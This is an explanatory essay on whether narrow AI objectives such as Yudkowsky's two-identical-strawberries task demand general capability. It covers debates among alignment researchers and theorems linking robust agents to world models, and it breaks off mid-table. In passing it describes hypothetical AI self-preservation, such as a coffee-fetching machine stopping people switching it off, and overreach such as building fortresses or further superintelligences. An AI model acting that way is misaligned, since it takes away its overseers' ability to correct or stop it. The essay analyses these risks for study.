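# Narrow tasks that demand general capability

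## What a narrow task is, and the example of the copied strawberry

A narrow objective is a goal that can be stated briefly and concerns a small, definite part of the world, such as opening a jammed door or repairing a particular watch. Narrow objectives matter in AI research because asking a very capable AI for one modest thing, rather than asking it to run an economy, looks safe. But the length of a goal doesn't indicate how much competence it requires. Some goals that fit in a sentence may be achievable only by a system that can learn, reason and plan across many unrelated kinds of problem, and such a system might be dangerous whatever its goal.

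In the standard example, an AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the level of cells but not of molecules, and then do nothing else. The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. He was using it by February 2018, when he talked with the neuroscientist Sam Harris on Harris's podcast, and he may well have used it earlier. In MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), he words the task as "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level." A few sentences later he adds the plate and the condition that the AI must not destroy the universe in the process. By 2022 alignment researchers were using the stricter ending, "do nothing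 else".

### What each part of the task tests

The requirement that the cells match is there to test capability. Without it, an AI could complete the task by buying strawberries. Yudkowsky told Harris that he picked this task because it is hard enough to force an AI to invent its own, quite sophisticated biotechnology, while being clearly possible under the laws of physics. It stays possible because the molecules inside the cells don't have to be arranged identically. A robot that has to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee has an equally narrow objective, but a person with a camera feed and a remote control could steer it through the task. Nobody knows the steps for copying a strawberry, so nobody could steer a machine through them.

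The demand for two strawberries specifically tests direction, meaning whether the makers can aim the system at what they have in mind. *Goal-concept identification*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays about alignment, isolates this problem with a simpler example. It discusses how to convey the request "give me a strawberry" so that the AI does not bring back a plastic or poisonous one. The article sets aside whether the AI might mug somebody for the fruit, what the side effects might be, and any philosophical doubt about what a strawberry is. Even then, if the makers hold real strawberries up to a camera, their examples fit "strawberry" and "strawberry-shaped image on this camera" equally well, and the AI could settle on either.

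Yudkowsky has a deeper worry, drawn from evolution, about which goals an AI would end up with. Natural selection optimised human ancestors only for passing on copies of their genes, but it produced generally intelligent humans with hundreds of little goals, none of which is passing on copies of genes. He expects something similar from current ways of training AI. A large system pushed hard enough toward some result may become generally intelligent without ever having that result as its goal. The analogy is contested, since engineers can inspect and correct a system during training in ways that evolution could not.

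"Do nothing else" tests restraint and is far more demanding than the 2018 condition. An AI that flattened a county to build a strawberry laboratory would still have met the 2018 condition, because the universe would survive. Nobody could satisfy "do nothing else" literally, since the atoms have to come from somewhere and the computers draw power. Under a workable reading, the AI gets a room full of supplies, or a football stadium if it needs one, and must not have any large effect on the world outside, whether it causes the effect directly or steers events toward it.

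Restraint in this sense is different from kindness. A thoroughly benevolent AI might fail the test, because nearly two people die every second around the world and an AI that cared about them would have a strong reason to keep acting after it had copied the strawberry. Some critics object that if even a well-aligned AI would fail, the task may be harder than anything people need a real AI to do. This is a good objection to the requirement that the AI do nothing else, but it doesn't apply to the requirements that the AI be able to copy a strawberry's cells and that people be able to direct it to that goal.

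Yudkowsky deliberately left ethics out of the example. Two strawberries on a plate raise no deep question about human flourishing, but he told Harris that "most of the difficulty is already contained" in getting them there without catastrophe. He put the share at 90% of the work, if not 99%, though he offered no calculation and the figures only express his conviction.

### Copying one strawberry, or making two that match

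The 2018 wording of the task differs slightly but importantly from the common retelling, in which the task is to duplicate a strawberry.

To copy a given strawberry, the maker has to find out where each of its cells is and what kind it is, then build a second fruit to that specification. If the measuring destroys the original, the maker has to build two. The original is whatever the plant happened to grow, including any effects of weather and bruising, so the maker can't make the job easier by choosing a convenient strawberry.

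Someone making any two matching strawberries doesn't need to measure an existing fruit. They can choose the variety, breed or edit the plant to grow as predictably as possible, control the light and temperature, grow a great many strawberries, and discard the failures. Quirks are fine as long as both fruits have them. Plant biology still makes this extremely difficult, but the maker can use trial and error, whereas copying an existing strawberry seems to require a new way of measuring and building living tissue.

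An argument that the task needs radically new technology may hold for copying an existing strawberry but not for making two that match. Yudkowsky's sentence, about making two identical strawberries, fits the second, easier version, although the technology he had in mind sounds more like what the first would need. Anyone who cites the example as proof that a short request can demand enormous intelligence should say which version they mean.

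### Five things that can be narrow

"Narrow" causes trouble because it can describe at least five different things, and a speaker can slide from one to another without noticing.

The word "narrow" can describe an objective, as when a householder asks a locksmith to open one door. It can describe what someone knows, as when a judge at a blind wine tasting scores a wine without seeing the label. It can describe the actions open to someone, such as a house-sitter who may water the plants but may not enter the study. It can describe a stretch of time, such as a babysitter's evening that ends at eleven. It can also describe the system doing the work, such as a pocket calculator, which can't do other kinds of tasks whatever instructions it is given.

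The locksmith is not narrow in that way. He can also drive a van, dispute a bill and notice a fire. The householder has narrowed the locksmith's objective but not his abilities. The strawberry task likewise sets a small objective, and its final instruction to do nothing else loosely limits the AI's actions. The task does not restrict what the AI may know, how many years it may take, or how it works inside.

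Another example shows that these limits can fail separately. In Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, the request is to paint all cars pink, and an AI could get this wrong in several ways. It might fill the far future with tiny pink cars, a failure to confine the objective to the cars that exist. It might paint everything pink to be sure of covering anything that could be a car. It might use white paint, which is cheaper, and shine pink light on it. Or it might build microscopic machines that keep replicating after the last car is painted, a failure to limit the task's time span. A person would rule out all four without thinking, and the problem Arbital poses is how to build a powerful AI that can be trusted to do the same.

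A narrow goal is easy to confuse with a bounded one, which is a goal that can be finished. "Paint all cars pink" is bounded but not small, since it covers the entire planet but is done once every car is pink. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is unbounded because making more is always better. The strawberry task is both small and bounded, but Yudkowsky pointed out to Harris that an AI could still work endlessly to push the probability of success closer to 1, for example by building giant fortresses around the strawberries.

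### General and specialist systems

A specialist system is an AI system built or trained for one kind of problem and unable to work outside it. The calculator on Harris's phone is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the human champion at the board game Go, could get better at Go but couldn't learn anything else. DeepMind used the same design for its successor, AlphaZero, to learn Go and then ran it again to learn chess. Yudkowsky called this a step toward generality, though well short of the human kind. The learning method was more general, but each player it produced was still a specialist.

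A general system can learn, reason and plan across many unrelated kinds of problem. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky emphasizes learning. Bees inherit the ability to build hives and beavers the ability to build dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. Humans can also work on the Moon, though evolution did nothing to prepare them for that environment.

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its cognitive abilities and in its proficiency at them. This comparison is useful because people can test it one ability at a time. But it measures generality against an adult human, and a machine's strengths and weaknesses may not be balanced the way a human's are.

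The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes that point further. He denies that intelligence lies on a single scale, with narrow systems at one end and general ones at the other. A machine may outdo every expert at one thing and fail at something a child can manage, and combining its strengths and gaps into one number requires arbitrary choices about what to count. Yudkowsky accepts that narrow and general form a spectrum in theory, but he thinks the spectrum reflects something real, roughly how well a creature copes with complicated problems in the real world. Chimpanzees may be better than people at fishing ants out of a nest with a stick, but he does not think this makes the two species hard to compare, because very little else depends on that skill.

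If Yudkowsky is right, an AI good enough to invent the biotechnology for copying a strawberry will probably be good at most other things, including the ones its makers would rather it were bad at. If Schwitzgebel is right, "as capable as a general agent" does not define a threshold, and it is more useful to ask which abilities the task would require. An AI that is brilliant at cell biology may or may not be good at deceiving people, and calling it general does not settle which.

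### Two claims that need separate evidence

People who bring up the strawberry task are usually making two claims at once.

The capability claim is that only a general system can meet certain narrow objectives. Computer scientists have long used the informal label "AI-complete" for tasks they suspect are like this. The claim is about the abilities a task requires, so its truth doesn't depend on how obedient AI systems are.

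The risk claim is that narrowing such a system's objective does not make it much less dangerous, because an objective specifies a result and leaves the means open. Yudkowsky borrows a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that you can't bring the coffee if you're dead. A sufficiently intelligent machine told only to fetch coffee already has a reason to stop people switching it off. For the strawberries, he lists other steps that would help, such as building more superintelligent systems. None of this depends on the objective being large. He also thinks a very intelligent system would not outgrow a trivial goal. He defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any level of intelligence could pursue almost any goal, including making paperclips.

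Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose only a general system can produce the strawberries, but general systems given a small, bounded goal take the easiest adequate route and then stop, as most human tradespeople do. The capability claim would be true and the risk claim false, because choosing a small goal would make the system much safer. Yudkowsky thinks such a machine is possible. He told Harris that with enough knowledge one could build almost any kind of mind, including one that does a single thing and leaves the world alone, but he fears that learning how will take a couple of years longer than building one carelessly.

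Suppose instead that specialist programs, working with a large team of biologists, could produce the strawberries. The capability claim would then be false, at least for this task. The risk claim could still be true of any general system given the same job, because the coffee argument does not depend on whether a simpler machine could have fetched the cup.

The claims do affect each other in practice. People can avoid the risk if a specialist can do the work; otherwise, they have to face it or go without the strawberries. But even when a specialist could do the work, a company that already runs a general system may well use that instead, because it costs less than building a specialist.

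## The argument that some narrow tasks need a general reasoner

People who defend the capability claim seldom set it out as an argument with premises. They make it in pieces, often while discussing something else. Put together, the pieces look like this:

1. The task fixes an outcome and leaves the procedure open.
2. Every route to the outcome passes through unsolved problems in several fields.
3. Nobody can list those problems in advance.
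4. So whatever does the task must acquire new knowledge as it goes and plan around obstacles that nobody foresaw.
5. An ability like that does not stay within one field, so whatever does the task is a general system.

The strawberry task plainly satisfies step 1. Step 2 is a claim about biology and engineering, and it could be false. Some people think the task is mostly laborious routine research. If they are right, the argument fails at step 2 for strawberries, though it might still work for curing cancer.

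People accept different steps of the argument. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI*, Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett (2024) defend the first four steps for large scientific projects and partly defend the fifth. They wrote it as MIRI researchers but speak only for themselves. Yudkowsky accepts all five. He defended the fifth at length in September 2021, when he debated the difficulty of alignment over several days of online chat with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who is more optimistic than he is. Ngo accepted that the world is complicated enough to require planning but doubted that skill at science brings so much else with it. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, is fairly confident about the planning in step 4 and much less so about what follows from it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology,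 agrees that hard tasks require wide knowledge but denies that a single agent has to hold it.

### Tasks that come without a recipe

Gillen and Barnett have in mind projects that take many people several years, such as the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program or curing cancer. They call a task "hard" if it has four properties. It has a large search space, meaning that the solver has to take many actions and only a tiny share of the possible sequences succeeds. It is outcome-oriented, meaning that people can describe the result they want but not the steps that lead to it. It is novel, so an AI has to do things its training did not cover. It is also diverse, requiring a wide range of skills.

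They illustrate outcome-orientation with the example of baking a cake. A cook with exact instructions only has to follow them, but a cook who is told only to "bake a cake" has to work out the steps. Curing cancer is like baking without a recipe. Doctors can describe a patient with no cancer cells left and no other harm done, but nobody can write down the actions that would achieve this outcome.

The argument depends on the combination of properties. Chess has an enormous search space, but chess programs play superbly without being able to do anything else, because no obstacles arise from outside chess. Someone designing a fusion rocket does face outside obstacles. In Gillen and Barnett's example, the designer has to test whether the supplier's steel is good enough and, if it isn't, renegotiate or find another supplier. A program that knew only metallurgy could run the test but couldn't deal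 with suppliers.

Gillen and Barnett infer that any AI able to do hard tasks will be approximately goal-directed, meaning that it will choose actions by their expected effect on the outcome and look for another route when one fails. Part of their reasoning is that computing a response to every possible obstacle in advance would take an enormous amount of computation, most of it wasted because any one project meets only a few of those obstacles. Waiting for an obstacle and then working out what to do takes much less. Stored responses also wouldn't cover an obstacle of a wholly new kind, whereas a system that represents the desired outcome can search for another way to reach it.

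Ngo and Yudkowsky reached the same point while discussing bureaucracy. When people don't trust an official to pursue a goal honestly, they write regulations instead. Yudkowsky said that a rulebook good enough to replace the goal would need a physically unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that", because the rules would have to cover every detail of a complicated world. Ngo agreed with this part of the argument.

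Gillen and Barnett then argue by induction. If an AI has overcome a hundred different obstacles on the way to some goal, they expect it to overcome the next obstacle of roughly the same sort. The strength of this argument depends on what counts as the same sort. Success on a hundred engineering problems is decent evidence that the AI can solve the next engineering problem, but weaker evidence that it can talk a government into granting a permit. The induction therefore supports step 4, that the solver can plan around new obstacles, better than it supports step 5, that this ability spreads to other fields.

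### What "goal-directed" means here

Gillen and Barnett also define goal-directedness formally, using mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing tells an observer about another. Write *a* for the AI's early actions, *s* for the state of the world some time later, and *g* for the AI's goal. The goal is about outcomes if

MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number. Once an observer knows how things turned out, learning what the AI did along the way adds almost nothing about whether it met the goal. To find out whether the baker has produced a cake, you look at the cake.

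A constraint, such as a rule against stealing eggs, works the other way round. Write *c* for the constraint and *s*₀ for the early states of the world. Then

MI(*s*; *c* | *a*, *s*₀) ≤ ε.

Someone who has watched the baker work learns almost nothing more from the finished cake about whether the baker followed the rule.

A real system would have some of each. Gillen and Barnett claim only that an AI has to be goal-directed enough to finish the task. They allow for constraints on how it pursues its goal, and for a good deal of clumsiness. A walking robot, for example, might recover from a gentle poke but be helpless once knocked flat. They also argue that present training methods would give such an AI the wrong goals, but that argument is part of the risk claim, and the capability claim doesn't depend on it.

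Trial and error offers a way around some of this when many attempts are feasible. A plant breeder who can grow a hundred thousand seedlings doesn't have to foresee what will go wrong, or even understand it, so long as she can recognise a success. Yudkowsky replies that, for the technologies he cares about, such as nanotechnology, nobody can make a million failed attempts, so an AI that succeeds must be applying what it learned from problems that allowed more trials. His reply fits the task of copying a particular strawberry better than the easier task of making any two that match.

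### Learning during the task

Step 4 also requires the solver to acquire new knowledge, which Gillen and Barnett divide into facts and skills. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out the mechanism of the nerve impulse through an experiment that depended on knowing that some squid have nerve fibres large enough to take an electrode. For skills, Gillen and Barnett point to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to invent Monte Carlo methods, a way of doing difficult integrals by random sampling. Earlier training could not have taught them this technique because it didn't exist yet.

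A human supervisor could decide what the AI should learn next. But the supervisor would have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities, and the research could advance only as fast as that understanding did. Some supervisors would end up asking the AI what it needed to learn and agreeing to whatever it proposed, which would leave the AI directing its own learning.

In a later review of *Without fundamental advances*, Gillen stood by the reasoning but wrote that he now usually starts from the need for true beliefs about the world, whereas the original started from the need for certain kinds of goals. He considers the two versions ultimately equivalent but finds that people read too much into talk of goals. The newer version suits the capability claim better because it is easier to say what a strawberry-maker would have to know about plant tissue than what it would have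 to want. It also connects the argument to theorems about how much a system must know about its environment to act well in it.

### Whether an AI could do the science and leave the acting to people

A commenter on Gillen and Barnett's report objected that scientific research is more like chess than the report suggests. A chess program searches hard for winning moves but does nothing to stop people switching it off, because its search stays inside the game. An AI could likewise search for good theories or designs without choosing them for their effects on the world. On this view, an AI that can build a fusion rocket is dangerous unless its makers take special precautions, but one that designs a rocket from general principles probably isn't.

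Barnett replied that science usually involves measurements and experiments, and that nobody has simulations good enough to get a fusion rocket right without them. People also judge research by whether it helps with what they are trying to do, so an AI that could tell good research from bad would have to take those people into account. The commenter conceded that an AI that did every part of science would have to act in the world and would be dangerous, but said people could still get plenty of science from an assistant that thinks up theories and leaves the experiments to them.

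Gillen then argued that a good rocket design is one that works when somebody builds it. He asked how an AI could reject a design that would fail because of weak metal unless it considered what would happen to the rocket. He accepted chess and formal proof as exceptions, because people can define a solution without mentioning the future. For cancer, the designers only know how to define success in terms of living patients. He saw a possible loophole, which was that the AI might optimise for an imaginary world that resembles the real one closely enough for designing rockets but not for anything more dangerous. The commenter said this was roughly the idea, and expected training to produce such a system by default because ignoring the real future is simpler. Gillen didn't see why it would be simpler, and the exchange ended there.

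Their disagreement is mostly about the risk claim. An AI that designs rockets for an imaginary world still has to know about metal, heat and manufacturing, so it needs nearly as much knowledge as one that designs them for ours. The objection does affect the capability claim in one respect, because people now do part of the job. If they run the experiments and deal with the steel company, the AI doesn't need to be able to do either.

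Some science already divides up like this. Astronomers still make discoveries in decades-old data from the Hubble Space Telescope, and an AI could do the same without pointing a telescope. But eventually a theory will depend on an observation nobody has made, and someone will have to work out how to make it.

### A version with more doubt in it

Jessica Taylor makes a similar argument in her own terms, aiming for a view close to Yudkowsky's. She is fairly confident that choosing actions by their consequences helps with complex problems, though some tasks, such as multiplying two large numbers, don't require this. A plumbing repair succeeds only if the sink works, so a system that aims for a working sink will tend to do better. Even a mathematician trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem has to plan which lines of thought to follow, what to write down and whom to talk to. An AI might not need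 notes or colleagues, but Taylor expects that on hard enough problems it would do better by planning its own thinking.

She is less confident that an AI built to solve hard abstract problems would also model the real world, but she still thinks it likely, depending on the problem. An AI with limited capacity can use it better if it learns where its problems come from. For example, knowing about people helps an AI describe pictures as a person would. An AI that writes formal proofs has less reason to learn about the world, because the rules determine what is correct. An AI that does arithmetic has hardly any reason to, since a simple method works on every sum.

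Taylor's next step, which she calls "somewhat speculative", is that an AI that models the real world may come to care about it. She imagines an AI mathematician that picks up a general aim from its work, such as a taste for a certain kind of beauty, and applies it to everything else. She admits that this AI would probably be worse at mathematics than one that cared only about the problems in front of it, but suggests that training might still produce it because it may be simpler and easier to find.

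This speculation isn't needed for a practical job like washing dishes, where succeeding already means changing something in the world. If such a job is hard enough, Taylor expects an AI that does it efficiently to be goal-directed over roughly the time the job takes. She worries less about systems that plan only over short spans.

The strawberry task is also a practical job, so the part of her argument that she trusts most applies to it. That part shows that the task requires planning, but gives little reason to think it requires broad ability. An AI could still plan very well about plant tissue and be incompetent at everything else.

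### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky defends step 5 partly by comparing it with driving. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. The builders can try to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't keep the ability out, because training finds very similar patterns for driving both. Yudkowsky thinks that proving theorems, chipping stone handaxes and manipulating people also overlap, though much less visibly. He told Ngo that humans have a visual cortex but no car-design cortex, yet they still design cars. He also asked readers of the Ngo and Yudkowsky transcript not to present any one reply as his main argument, because he tailors his replies to the person he is talking to.

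The comparison explains what he believes but gives little reason to believe it. He and Ngo disagreed about whether cell biology is as close to psychology as driving a red car is to driving a blue one, and nobody knows whether it is. The comparison only works as an illustration because everyone already knows that a car's colour makes no difference to driving it.

Later in the exchange, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why training should produce a general intelligence sooner than some other system that scores equally well. Yudkowsky answered that some problems are difficult because they require dealing with many subproblems. Training could find a separate trick for each subproblem, but he expects it to first find overlapping patterns that cover many of them at once.

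If the mechanism is real, the ability should spread further when the subproblems are more varied. A thousand subproblems in plant biology would encourage patterns that work across plant biology, but it would take a mixture of biology, machine-building, budgeting and negotiation to encourage patterns that work nearly everywhere. Step 5 is therefore only as strong for a given task as step 2, the claim that the route runs through several fields.

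Yudkowsky also argued by analogy that asking for less doesn't make such a task much easier. In the sixteenth century, making a single dose of an mRNA vaccine would have been nearly as hard as making millions, because almost all the difficulty lies in becoming able to make the first one. The same goes for two strawberries compared with a warehouse full.

Ngo replied that skills which go together in humans may not go together in machines. Human brains evolved in a harsh environment where acquiring power was an advantage, and evolution hardly selected for scientific ability. An AI trained mostly on scientific problems would have a different history, so Ngo thought it could become very good at science well before it became good at pursuing goals in the world. He pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky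 replied that GPT-3 had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns and was a poor guide to systems with deeper ones. Later systems are far more capable than GPT-3, so it is now weak evidence for either side.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI would pick up abilities that its training didn't reward. Ngo suggested that an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might be excellent at those but lose track of what it was doing over a week or a month, since its training had never rewarded it for remembering that long. Yudkowsky brought up Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained to attend to about 380 tokens (small pieces of text) and turned out to handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase and said a hundredfold increase would surprise him a little, though he assumed that it would happen eventually.

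Yudkowsky and Ngo each accused the other side of a bias. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what underlies two skills will imagine them to be more separate than they are. Ngo said that people also lump together abilities they don't understand. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would expect any creature that can see to be able to hear. Both biases seem real, but they lead to opposite errors, and neither man could say which bias was larger.

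Yudkowsky conceded that an AI might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, by combining a vast memory for shallow patterns with a very deep search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He considered science harder for three reasons. People have to understand and judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and in most kinds of science it has to design experiments, which means choosing a set-up for its consequences. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would not have to design experiments, and he placed this case somewhere between mathematics and active science.

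This makes step 5 a matter of degree. How general a system has to be depends on how much of this work it must do itself. Making the strawberries would require forming hypotheses about living tissue and running experiments to test them, which puts the task at the demanding end of Yudkowsky's scale unless people do some of the work.

### How many abilities a simple reward can call for

*Reward is enough* (David Silver, Satinder Singh and colleagues, 2021) reaches a related conclusion from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. It proposes that intelligence and its various abilities can all be understood as ways of getting reward in a rich environment. In one example, an agent gets a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it might have to recognise and handle pebbles, learn how tides move them, persuade people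 to help, invent new machinery or even found a pebble-collecting corporation. Collecting pebbles is a very narrow objective, so the example seems to support the capability claim.

"Reward is Enough" supports this argument less than it seems to. The paper argues that a simple reward could be enough to produce general ability, which doesn't show that a particular task can't be done without it. Its agent's goal is also unbounded, and the corporation is worthwhile because the demand for pebbles is endless. Someone who wants two pebbles can just pick them up. The strawberry task also stops at two, so if it requires many abilities, the reason must be that making even one pair is so difficult.

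*Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), a reply by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, objects to a different part of the proposal, the reduction of everything an agent should care about to a single number. Animals have several drives that can conflict, such as hunger and fear, and a designer who adds up competing objectives in advance loses information that the agent may need when priorities change. The paper also argues that a powerful AI maximising one number would be unsafe, and it favours agents that keep track of several objectives separately. Even if all of this is true, the pebble-collector would still need its many abilities. The reply matters more to the risk claim, because a single score for strawberries would leave out a second objective such as "do nothing else".

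### Wide knowledge without a single agent

Drexler objects to step 5. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he argues that people confuse knowing a great deal about the world with being an agent that pursues goals in it, when one can exist without the other. For example, a first-rate translator of chemistry papers, divorce petitions and football reports has to know something about chemistry, divorce and football, but a translation system could have all that knowledge and still do nothing except translate.

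Drexler also argues that a collection of AI services could have very broad ability. Each service does a bounded job with limited resources and then delivers its result. One might design proteins, while another checks the designs for toxicity. The collection can grow because existing services can help develop new ones. Together they might be able to do anything a single superintelligent agent could. Drexler expects AI development to move in this direction because engineers already work in a similar way.

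This doesn't affect the first four steps. The project as a whole still has to acquire knowledge in several fields and plan around surprises, but it no longer follows that any one system in it can do all of that. If "a general system" can mean the entire collection, perhaps including the people who run it, then step 5 still holds but is much less alarming. If it has to mean a single AI that learns and plans across many fields, step 5 needs a further argument that the work can't be divided.

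Human projects seem to show that a large task can be divided among specialists, since no single person could have built the Apollo rockets. But everyone who worked on Apollo was a general reasoner, and the project depended on that. A welder who saw that a drawing made no sense could ask the person who drew it, while a service that can only weld would follow the drawing anyway.

The services would therefore need a capable coordinator. Suppose a strawberry project has one service that maps plant tissue and another that builds it. The mapping service sorts cells into forty types, but the building service can make only twenty-five of them. Both services have done their jobs properly, but somebody still has to notice the mismatch and decide whether to commission a better builder or switch to a strawberry with simpler tissue. This takes some understanding of both fields and a memory of what the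 project has already tried. The coordinator also has to break the original request into jobs that the services can do, which is difficult if, as step 3 claims, nobody can list the problems in advance.

If a single AI does all this coordinating, it has the ability that step 4 describes, so the manager is itself a general system. Drexler would divide up the manager's job too, with some services proposing plans, others criticising them and people choosing among them. This should help with judging plans, but it is less clear that it would help with noticing a problem that no service was assigned to look for.

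The alternative is for people to coordinate the services themselves. Gillen and Barnett think people would be too slow. In their example, an AI assistant does research in pieces that would each take a human four hours. To speed up research thirtyfold, a researcher who works twelve hours a day would need 360 hours of work from the assistant each day, or 90 pieces. That leaves eight minutes to understand each result and assign the next piece. Nobody could follow a new field of science at that rate, so in practice the AI would choose the direction of the research.

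But the eight minutes come from the demand for a thirtyfold speed-up, and the strawberry task has no deadline. A team willing to work at human speed could do the coordinating itself, use specialist services for the rest, and get its two strawberries without a general AI, provided people can solve the problems that no service covers.

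## What theorems say about tasks and models of the world

So far the case for the capability claim rests on examples and informal reasoning, but some researchers have tried to prove part of it. They ask whether an agent that reliably succeeds must contain a world model, meaning information from which someone could predict how actions affect the agent's environment. A proof would help establish how much a strawberry-maker has to know. It would not settle the capability claim, because a general system also has to learn and plan, and a system could hold a lot of information without doing either.

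### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt is the good regulator theorem. A regulator is anything that keeps something else steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure. People still quote the title as proof that good control requires a model.

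The theorem itself proves much less. It concerns regulators that always respond the same way to the same state of the system, and the "model" is this fixed pattern of responses. The pattern can be trivial. If the best setting for a heater is "on" whatever the weather, then a heater that is always on counts as a model of the weather. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, complains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen in mathematics.

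*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes apparent counterexamples from artificial life, where researchers have built many systems that do their jobs without any obvious model. The paper proves that an observer can interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as if it had a model. This result concerns how people may describe the agent, so it does little to establish what the agent must contain.

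### One task in many circumstances

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a more useful result about an agent with a single fixed task. The agent observes some facts about its environment, makes a decision and receives a score, called the utility, that depends on both the decision and the environment. The environment can change. Someone might hold one of its variables at a fixed value, shift it by a constant, reverse it, or choose at random among several such changes. The agent learns what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions.

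Its regret, δ, is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy:

δ = (expected utility of the best policy) − (expected utility of the agent's policy).

If the best policy would average 90 points and the agent averages 87, its regret is 3.

Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has zero regret under every change of this kind, its decisions across those changes are enough to reconstruct a causal model of everything that influences the utility. A causal model describes what would happen if someone intervened, as well as which things tend to occur together. For example, it would include the fact that a falling barometer and a storm occur together, and also that pushing the needle down won't bring rain. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

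The paper's example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and causes side effects, and the doctor can't experiment on the patients to learn how they now differ. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A medical AI with the same ability would have to know this too.

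*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the intuition behind the theorem. The agent has to know how the direct causes of utility affect it in order to cope with changes to those causes. It has to know what affects those causes in order to cope with changes one step further back, and so on upstream. The proof recovers the causal model's parameters by mixing two changes in varying proportions and finding the mixture at which the agent's decision flips.

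This is the closest thing to a theorem about narrow objectives. A task with a single decision and a single score can still require broad knowledge if many things influence the outcome. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, which bears on the risk claim. An agent with a good causal model has enough information to find good policies for any other utility that depends on the same variables. Narrowing the doctor's task to sorting patients would therefore leave the doctor's knowledge just as usable for other goals.

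The theorem has demanding conditions, though. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment. Its decision must also have no effect on the parts of the environment that determine its score. That fits diagnosis and prediction better than it fits a task like making strawberries, where almost everything the agent does affects its environment. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this condition, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

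### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of those probabilities.

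The simplest goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal is an ordered sequence of such subgoals, or several alternative sequences joined by "or". Its depth, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. To choose well, the robot has to judge which is more likely to work.

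The paper measures the agent's competence by a failure rate, which it also calls δ. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must achieve it with probability at least 0.6. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every composite goal of depth *n* or less. Write *P* for the true probability of some transition and *P̂* for the estimate that an outsider can extract from the agent's choices. Then

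|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 and a maximum depth of 101 has an error of at most 0.075. Raising the depth to 1,001 lowers this bound to 0.024. Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 1,001 does only a tenth as well as it might, but its error is at most 0.071, slightly below the bound for the much more reliable agent at depth 101. When the failure rate is very small and the depth is large, Richens and colleagues find that the error shrinks faster, on the order of δ/√*n* + 1/*n*.

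The bound is less informative about rare events. If a transition happens 1% of the time, the error limit for the agent at depth 101 is about 0.015. That is larger than the transition's probability, so the agent might treat the event as impossible and still be within the limit. This could matter in a long project, where a rare accident may ruin months of work.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must achieve with its next step while its choices reveal nothing about the size of the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

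### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. For example, a robot faces a sticky drawer that opens on 35% of attempts, and someone who doesn't know this figure wants to infer it from the robot's behaviour. They give the robot a composite goal with two alternatives. In 20 attempts, the drawer must open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The robot has to commit to one alternative with its first move, by turning left for "at most *k*" or right for "more than *k*".

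The chance of each result follows from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | at most 7 |
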